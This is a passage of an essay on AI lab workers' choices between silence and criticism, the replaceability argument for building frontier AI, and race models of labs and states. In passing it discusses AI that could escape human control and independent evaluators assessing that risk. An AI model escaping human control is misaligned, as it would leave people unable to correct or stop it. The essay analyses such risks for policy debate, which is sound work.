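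| Outsider | The lab shows him things it would otherwise hide | He changes decisions, or warns someone who can | The lab would cut him off and find a more compliant adviser |
| Critic of the most careful lab | A good reputation brings the lab staff, customers or political weight | The lab makes its rivals or the law safer | The criticism sends people to worse labs and doesn't improve this one |

On outcomes alone, the insider should stay quiet only if

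f × (I_me − I_sub) > C

Here f is how much speaking would raise her chance of losing the position, I_me is the good she would do in it, I_sub is the good her substitute would do in it, and C is the good the criticism would do. Suppose she has a 10 percent chance of changing a decision worth 100 units, and her substitute would have a 4 percent chance. Keeping her in the position is then worth 6 units. If public criticism has a 3 percent chance of changing the same decision, silence is better only if speaking adds more than 50 percentage points to her chance of losing the position. If she forgets that her substitute would do some good too, she will put that threshold at 30 points. If she never uses her influence, silence isn't justified at any value of f.

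### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but often not what. People who stay and complain can explain the problem, but managers may ignore them if they seem unlikely to leave. Easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation then loses its best-informed complaints. Loyalty keeps some of these people in the organisation long enough to be heard.

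This is a good argument for staying at a lab, but only for someone who complains after deciding to stay. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), by James Thomson, an official who did leave, had described their reasoning as the "effectiveness trap", in which an official gives way on today's issue to be effective on a later one, then does the same when the later one arrives. Hirschman added that the worse an organisation behaves, the more important it can seem to keep a moderating person inside. A worried employee may therefore think her lab needs her more than ever just after it has weakened a safety promise, and by that reasoning nothing the lab does could ever be a reason to speak.

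### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this in Vox on 17 May, the week that Leike and Sutskever left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, had refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

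Altman wrote the next day that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and had been changing the paperwork for about a month. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Within a week of the first article, the company told former employees that it would not take their shares and released most of them from the promise.

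People who have left a company no longer have influence inside it to protect, so the insider's argument can't explain their silence, but money can. The agreements also misled other people. An applicant in 2023 who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI might have been reassured, not knowing what they had signed. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included similar clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

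On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI. Four still did, and all four signed anonymously. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks from AI involve nothing illegal. They asked the companies to

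- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks,
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation,
- accept open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets,
- and not punish anyone who goes public after other channels have failed.

All of these would lower f. Employees have since gained some protection. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 ruled out agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects certain employees of large developers who report catastrophic dangers to managers or the authorities, but it does not cover posting concerns on social media.

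### When staff objected

Internal objections have changed a few large decisions. Google gave up Project Maven after thousands of employees protested. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Hirschman would have expected the threat of exit to make their voice effective, but they used it to get Altman reinstated, not to make the company more cautious.

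Smaller groups have had less success. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time before he resigned, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. In August, several of them told Time magazine they had received no meaningful response.

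These cases understate what people achieve in private. If a researcher talks her manager out of a reckless experiment, neither of them announces it. But she knows it happened, so anyone who claims quiet influence should be able to name a decision it changed.

Criticising a company from the inside can also put the critic's position at risk. In October 2023 Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that compared the company unfavourably with Anthropic. According to The New York Times, Altman reproached her for it and OpenAI's leaders discussed removing her. She lost her seat when he returned in November, though by then she had also voted to dismiss him. Two years later Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company for sending subpoenas to non-profits that opposed it. He wrote that the post was "possibly a risk to my whole career", but he kept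 his job.

### Hubinger backs a colleague and stays

Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is a better test of whether speaking forfeits influence, because he leads alignment science at the company he was talking about. He agreed about the danger and, as Stanciuc reported, wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track to". He stayed in his post after writing this. Another senior insider, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote two days before Coxon resigned that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, in a statement quoted by Curi and colleagues.

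Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published his call to slow down, and NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Altman was urging caution too. The staff who spoke up may have contributed, but Amodei gives two other reasons for his change of mind: the speed at which AI had begun to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face. More than 1,000 lab employees had also endorsed a slowdown in July.

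The effect on the public is easier to see. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research that suggests AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. A backlash began almost immediately. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X and found that attacks on safety advocates rose sharply after the resignation. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. Johnston runs a group that campaigns against the labs' conduct, so he is involved in the dispute, but he published the pattern of posts he relied on.

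Hubinger's reply, coming from a senior person, also made it less risky for the next person to speak, which a resignation alone could not have done. According to paddo, Coxon had written that AI executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and "express fear privately". When most people voice their fears only in private, each employee sees few colleagues speaking and concludes that few agree.

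Hubinger's case supports only limited conclusions. He praised his employer in the same post, and its chief executive soon agreed with most of what Coxon had written. A junior engineer who called for Anthropic to stop training models might fare worse. Hubinger's estimate is also evidence of what insiders believe rather than of how dangerous AI is. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks that many lab employees, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch, and that complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. Still, an employee who hides even her estimate of the danger to keep her influence should now be able to say why she would be treated worse than Hubinger was.

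### Outsiders with access to lose

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic in October 2026 over a draft federal AI bill it was circulating in Congress. He listed nine things the company had done that seemed at odds with its warnings. In a long reply, reported by Mowshowitz, Amodei called the criticism constructive and honest, conceded that the company could have handled three of the nine better, and defended the rest. He added that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism "basically every day".

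So at Anthropic, at least, a harsh critic can still get the chief executive's attention, though that may not give the critic influence. The head of Anthropic's federal affairs team also answered critics of the bill, but he gave ground on details without acknowledging the main problem, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Someone who stays quiet to keep access to a lab may be getting equally polite answers, and has also given up public pressure.

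Other labs may react differently. OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin and others in 2025. An outsider therefore has to estimate f for the particular lab, ideally by finding out what happened to the last person who criticised it.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. They also accuse it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit itself. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center's more specific complaints, including that Anthropic presents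 self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and that in February it dropped its promises to pause unilaterally.

The signers include psychologist Steven Pinker, Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. Christopher Kutz, a philosopher who writes about complicity, also signed, as did Connor Leahy, who once decided not to release his copy of GPT-2, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 names by 24 November. The range is impressive, but Verdon and a campaigner for a pause presumably want opposite things from Anthropic, so the number of names is weak support for any one of the charges.

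A defender of Anthropic can reply that the statement targets the wrong firm. Anthropic's rivals are racing too, as the signers acknowledge, and some have done less for safety. In his answer to Calvin, Amodei says that Anthropic delayed Mythos, clashed with the Pentagon, backed SB 53, put strict biological safeguards on its models and refused to sell to companies based in China, all at a cost to its business. If the firm that makes such sacrifices gets the harshest criticism, other firms may conclude that they would gain nothing by making them. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

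The signers answer that Anthropic alone presents itself as a safety company and profits from doing so. Nate Soares, a signer who posts as So8res, adds that he is unsure whether it can be moral to build something that threatens everyone on the grounds that you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

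Silence would have been the better choice only if the criticism moved money, staff or political support from Anthropic to worse labs. The criticism doesn't seem to have cost the company much money. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, the share sale raised a record of more than $81 billion, although nobody knows what it would have raised without the criticism. The effect on recruitment is unknown and depends on where the people who turn Anthropic down go instead.

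Not criticising the most careful lab also undermines the reason for having one. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which labs compete to be safer. That works only if outsiders reward a lab for improving and criticise it for slipping back. If critics spare whichever lab is ahead on safety, that lab only has to stay slightly ahead of the others. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as possibly the best of the alternatives and still not good enough, which gives readers a reason not to move to a worse lab. The November statement would have been fairer and more useful if it had made that comparison and named a change that would satisfy its signers.

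### Evaluators who can see and publish

Employees who criticize their company risk their jobs, and most outsiders see little of its work. Embedded evaluators are an attempt to combine an employee's access with an outsider's freedom to speak. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun working with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who have company equipment and desks. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

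METR soon used this freedom in responding to a report Anthropic had published in August on the risks of its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In public, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR could publish this by agreement, whereas an employee who pointed it out in public would have been revealing confidential information.

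METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers, which may be true, but readers can't check it. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they rarely do when an employee keeps quiet.

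Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned in September against relying on judgements that outsiders can't examine. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't simply certify that a lab has passed. To develop such methods, researchers need to see the evidence.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end its access at will. Gyges wrote this before METR published its November findings, which show that it will contradict Anthropic on at least some points.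 But the objection about access still holds, because an evaluator whom a lab can dismiss has the same reason to hold back criticism as any other outsider.

A law requiring labs to admit evaluators would remove much of that reason, especially if the lab could not choose or dismiss them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei has since included embedded evaluators among his proposed principles for legislation. In the meantime, a worried employee at a lab that already has evaluators can show them a problem and let them decide whether to report it, if her contract and the evaluators' agreement allow it. She can do this without resigning or posting about the problem.

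### Telling strategy from habit

Strategic silence and habitual silence look the same to other people, and can feel the same to the person staying silent. Someone who is holding back for a purpose can write down what she is trying to achieve, when she will check whether it has worked, and what would make her speak sooner.

For example, an engineer who thinks her lab is about to release a model with poor monitoring might write: "I am keeping quiet because I want a second team to test the monitoring first. The release committee meets on 1 March. If it refuses the test, or if the company releases the model before then, I will tell the board, and if the board does nothing within two weeks I will say publicly that I disagree." A colleague could check every part of this, but could not check "I am keeping quiet so that I can have influence when it really matters", because it includes no date and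 no event that would count as mattering.

The line should be something the lab does, not how she feels about it, because her feelings may change gradually along with her colleagues'. She should also find out beforehand what she can lawfully reveal, whether she could afford to lose the job, and who else would speak out with her. The friend who keeps her answers from before she joined can keep this note too.

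When the date comes, she may have a good reason to wait longer, such as the committee postponing its meeting or agreeing to half of what she wanted. She can then set one new date and write down what has changed. If nothing has changed and she has not raised the matter with anyone who could act on it, she has not been using her influence and should stop counting it as a reason for silence.

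## Building AI because a worse developer would

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed better for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". By the end of the year the two men had co-founded OpenAI.

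The email is a very brief statement of the strong form of the replaceability argument. Google is the substitute, and p is assumed to be close to 1. The email includes no explanation of why Google would do worse, and no discussion of whether Google would hurry if it had a rival.

If a company builds AI only because others would do it less safely, it ought to stop once an equally careful project is ahead. This conclusion was not in the email, but OpenAI adopted it in its 2018 charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. The promise might apply, for example, when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. But OpenAI alone would judge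 which projects qualified, and it has not stopped competing with any of them.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and made a similar case for a third lab. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed that promise in February 2026, arguing in the new policy that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Time, Anthropic still promised to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

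Musk, who had left OpenAI and founded xAI, used the weak form. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes him as saying in June 2025 that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. It also notes that AI researchers now often answer critics by saying China would otherwise build the technology first, though they gave a different reason when OpenAI began. Altman's substitute in 2015 was Google. The change isn't suspicious in itself, since China's labs were much weaker then, but each new substitute needs its own estimates of p and H_sub.

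### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on the British bomb project because he feared a German bomb, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos early in 1944. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their attempt. He asked to leave because, as he recalled in a 1985 essay, the whole purpose of his being there was gone.

In the earlier test's terms, p had fallen to 0. Nobody was going to build the bomb first if the Allies stopped, so they no longer had a worse developer to beat, and anyone who still wanted to build it needed a different justification.

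Almost all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. He thought the most common reason was scientific curiosity, since they wanted to see whether the bomb would work before debating its use. Others had a new reason to continue, the hope that it would shorten the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat's departure probably did not delay the bomb. It also could not prompt his colleagues to reconsider, because he agreed to tell them he was leaving for personal reasons.

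AI companies still have rivals, so none of them is in the position Rotblat was in when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. But he could say what would change his mind, because he had joined to stop Germany from being the only country with an atomic bomb. A lab that builds AI because "others" would has no such test, since there will always be some other developer it could point to.

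### Amodei's case for Anthropic

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, gives the fullest defence of the company's existence. Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how developers train their models, test them and hold them back, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He concludes that a company that does these things well can make the risk from the whole industry lower than it would be if the company didn't exist.

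Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He claims to change what rivals do, rather than take their place, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and tells the public about risks, which improves oversight of all developers. It also competes for staff. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

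In the formula, this is a negative R. Cruder versions of the argument fail because building a careful system doesn't stop anyone else from building a careless one. But if Anthropic makes the careless lab more careful, it can lower the total risk even though both labs build their systems.

Amodei also acknowledges that while a leading company can push others to improve more strongly, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly and made many mistakes, though he thinks its record supports the strategy. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully.

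That footnote is the part of the argument most open to criticism. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and induces others to join both. If practices at "the top" are still badly inadequate, as he believes, then improving them this way doesn't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence, especially when Anthropic could raise other developers' standards from second place. Amodei would need to show that the extra influence Anthropic gets from leading outweighs the time everyone loses, but he gives only examples of that influence and doesn't estimate the lost time.

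The evidence for this influence is mixed. Rival labs did imitate Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, which is the kind of effect Amodei describes. But the story about job candidates comes from Amodei, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name whichever practice will please Anthropic, giving the other company a false idea of what matters in recruiting. When Anthropic's models were still at the second level of its safety scale, Amodei said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that "our commitments have held up pretty well" and contrasted this with some other companies. Anthropic's commitment to pause did not last, and if rivals copied its promises, they may also copy its decision to withdraw them.

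In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks it clearly comes second to commercial ambition. He notes that by September Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. This is a reason not to base H_me on the company's stated intentions, though it doesn't refute the argument about total risk.

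*Making Sense of the Death Race* makes the more basic objection that any engineer would refuse to open a bridge with the odds of disaster that Amodei gives for AI. He has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, whereas bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. But if an engineer refuses to build a bridge, the bridge usually doesn't get built, while Amodei thinks that if he refuses to build AI, others will build something worse. The comparison shows that nobody should accept this level of risk if there is a way to avoid it, but not that one company would avoid it by closing.

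Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's exit agreement, thinks the companies should stop using their computing power to improve models. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the researchers and employees involved in scaling up AI "are doing something wrong". A lab that did as he suggests could still exist, publish safety research and sell its current models. Amodei's comparison with a world that has no Anthropic leaves out this option, because the company already exists and now has to choose how fast to go.

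### How the rival's reaction changes the answer

Suppose there are two labs, yours careful and the other careless. The table gives an illustrative chance of catastrophe for each combination of choices.

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You race | 18% | 10% |
| You hold back | 20% | 2% |

If the rival races, the world is slightly safer with you in the race, because you might finish first. Now suppose the rival races with probability 0.9 if you do. Racing gives

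0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 10% = 17.2%

If the rival takes no notice of you, holding back gives

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%

so racing lowers the risk by one percentage point. But if your restraint reduces the chance that the rival races to 0.6, holding back gives

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2% = 12.8%

and racing adds 4.4 points. The two choices break even when your restraint reduces the rival's probability from 0.9 to about 0.84. A careful lab could therefore be right about its rival's carelessness, and right that the rival will probably race whatever happens, and still make the world more dangerous by racing.

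Labs have much better evidence for the 0.9 than for the figure they would need to compare it with, because they have mostly watched their rivals while they were racing too. The few times a lab slowed down are more informative. When OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, Anthropic kept going, which suggests that a short pause has little effect on a rival that isn't invited to join it.

The one-point advantage also depends on the 18 percent figure, which assumes that you stay as careful in a close race as you would be alone. If the pressure leads both labs to cut corners and raises the figure to 21 percent, racing gives 19.9 percent, which is worse than the 18.2 percent from holding back even if the rival ignores you. Amodei's argument works in the opposite direction. If your example makes the rival more careful and lowers the figure to 14 percent, racing gives 13.6 percent. That is far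 better than 18.2 percent, but still slightly worse than the 12.8 percent from holding back if the rival responds.

Suppose the other lab uses the same table with the roles reversed. It considers itself the careful one, and it too calculates 17.2 percent against 18.2. Both labs race, and each can cite the other's racing as proof that its 0.9 was reasonable. Without either lab lying or being greedy, they end up with an 18 percent risk when they could have had 2 percent.

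In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin says the companies view their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But assurance would not help in a true prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. With the risks in the table, a lab that cares only about catastrophe should race if its rival races and hold back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither runs off after a rabbit. An agreement is much easier to keep in a stag hunt, since nobody gains by breaking it as long as the others comply.

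The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again if the prize is large enough. Racing while the rival holds back raises the risk from 2 to 10 percent. A lab that would accept those 8 extra percentage points of risk to be the only winner will race even if its rival has stopped. So a chief executive who says "we would stop if they did" is making a claim about the company's own values as well as its rivals', and outsiders can ask for evidence of both.

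In a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), Matthew Barnett argues that the labs don't have the usual kind of coordination problem. A factory can push its pollution onto other people, but a lab that destroys the world kills its own staff and investors too, and if AI goes well, nearly everyone shares the benefits. On this view, the labs race because they disagree about how large the risk is, not because each gains by cheating. Barnett is right that disagreement about the facts explains a good deal. But the profits, power and fame of finishing first are not shared equally, and many people in the labs who think the risk is large say they feel unable to stop.

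### Two models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects caution. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, using the winning team's s. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.

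Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, and is thinking of cutting its safety by a tiny amount. This slightly raises its chance of winning, by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. Teams go on cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

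s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ set at 1, it works out as follows.

| Number of teams | Rival's success as bad as disaster (e = 1) | Rival's success half as good as one's own (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

The pattern in these figures matters for the replaceability argument, though the figures are not forecasts. A founder who starts a third lab because the first two are careless moves the race down a row. The new lab doesn't help by being careful, because in this model no team is careful by temperament, and all of them face the same incentives and end up with the same s. A defender of Anthropic will object, correctly, that this leaves out the founders' values, but the model does show how strong those values would have to be to withstand the pressure of the race.

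People who justify racing by describing how terrible a rival's victory would be are arguing for a high e, and if they persuade their colleagues, everyone takes fewer precautions. In Barnett's picture, developers share the benefits whoever wins. That is close to e = 0, where all the teams choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and e and μ both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. Although this seems to favour secrecy, they note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance over time. In this model, a low shared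 risk sustains perpetual racing, a high one rules it out, and hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. In a single sprint, a team that knows it is narrowly behind is tempted to take risks, whereas over a longer period each firm has to see what its rival is doing to know whether it is keeping its word.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), from the University of Chicago, models firms that divide limited money and computing power between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI is more dangerous when it comes.

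The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that does so. The firms race even then, because a firm that drops out still faces danger from the others. Each firm compares that danger with the danger it would create itself, and finds that it may as well compete. Every firm can therefore follow the replaceability argument correctly and still help to produce something that all of them expect to have negative value.

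*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for two sides that each fear being overtaken. A catastrophe would hurt both sides whoever caused it, so it cancels out when each decides whether to move first, leaving only the fear of coming second. A government that treats coming second as infinitely bad will not wait, however great the danger.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about policy than this may suggest. Mergers, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves and the entry of a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. The case of the public project gives Anthropic's founders some support, because it shows that a careful entrant can do good even though extra entrants are usually harmful. But unlike Anthropic, a public project has no shareholders to satisfy. According to the Harris School of Public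 Policy's *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence*, a firm's credible commitment to slow down can also slow its rivals. In the earlier example, that reaction lowered the figure for holding back from 18.2 to 12.8 percent.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the argument to countries on the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause," and if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Curi and colleagues reported his remarks alongside warnings from OpenAI's chief scientist. President Trump made a similar point, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", in a post that Mills quotes.

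Bessent makes three claims that need different evidence: that China would keep building AI if America paused, that it would then pull ahead, and that this would be worse than anything else that might happen.

China's current behavior is a poor guide to what it would do if America paused, because America is racing too. Larks, a commenter on Sharpe's post, listed three ways in which an American pause might fail to tighten the race. China might take a commanding lead and have more time for safety than anyone had before. It might pause as well, since it would have less reason to hurry. Or it might be forced to slow down, because its companies had been copying American models and smuggling American chips. Larks suggested imagining that China had credibly paused by itself, and asking how many of the benefits would also follow from an American pause. There are small signs that China's position isn't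 fixed. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a sideshow, and the White House has taken steps with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

The second claim looks weaker than politicians usually suggest, at least over the next year or two. Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less efficient. The estimate covers only two sites, so it doesn't measure the gap between the countries. Chinese models have also stayed within months of American ones despite the chip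 shortage. Limited computing power therefore doesn't stop a country from following the leader, but overtaking is harder because a country that moves ahead no longer has a leader to copy.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If so, a six-month American pause would shrink the US lead by less than six months.

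Carl Shulman, one of the three people behind the 2013 race model, makes the most careful case against an American pause in the same discussion under Sharpe's post. He accepts that both governments could stop their own companies from building AI that might overthrow them. But he argues that the closer the race, the less slack either country has for safety work, and the more convinced of the danger a government must be before it acts. If America pauses alone, it uses up its lead early, when a delay does less good, and has less left for later, when it might badly need one. Shulman agrees with Larks that followers would slow down somewhat, but he expects the gap to close anyway, with much of the slowing coming too early to matter. He compares a unilateral pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China keep theirs.

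Shulman's argument is about when a leading developer should use its lead to slow down. Amodei thinks it made little sense to slow down in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes in the September essay that models are now an almost endless source of insight, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. On his account, B in the formula was close to zero in 2023 and has since become large. If he is right, it is worth giving up some of the lead now. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to restrain China, such as tighter controls on chip exports.

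Bessent's third claim, that nothing else would matter, amounts to setting e to 1. A government might reasonably fear what an authoritarian state would do with superintelligence it could control, and Amodei shares that fear. But if nobody can control it, it makes no difference which country builds it. In *Who'll win AI race?*, an interview by Sweet (2026), the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas, while AI that escapes human control would be a problem for everyone.

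*Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that electricity, cars and computers made some inventors rich but hardly changed the balance of power, and every developed country soon had all three. AI would be different if it could improve itself so quickly that a six-month lead became insurmountable overnight. But then its builders would have no time to check whether it still did what they wanted, so safety would matter more than ever. People therefore contradict themselves when they say that AI is an ordinary technology and also that their country can't spare time for safety because it must win. The argument is less comforting than when it first appeared, because labs now report that AI is speeding up its own development, but this strengthens the case for caution at least as much as the case for speed.

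*Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that racing would do more harm and bring less benefit than its supporters believe. It also expressed doubt that the two countries were racing to AGI at the time. A congressional commission had nonetheless recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rotblat's experience suggests that such a programme should start by finding out what the other side is doing, and keep checking.

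### Promises that depend on other promises

Shulman wants states to agree on limits, enforce them on their own companies and reassure one another that they are doing so. This is a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back if named others do too. It suits a developer who sincerely believes the replaceability argument, because the developer's only stated reason for not holding back is that others won't.

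The earlier figures show why. Suppose you offer to hold back if your rival does, and race if it refuses. If there is a 30 percent chance that it accepts and keeps its word, the risk is

0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 17.2% = 12.6%

compared with 17.2 percent if you race without making the offer. You never end up as the only one holding back, so you have given up very little by asking. Cheating does less damage than one might expect. Even if a rival that signed had a 50 percent chance of secretly racing, the risk under the agreement would be 11 percent. But these figures assume that the two of you are the only developers who matter. If a third lab outside the agreement keeps the risk at 15 percent however the two of you behave, even perfect compliance gains only about two points.

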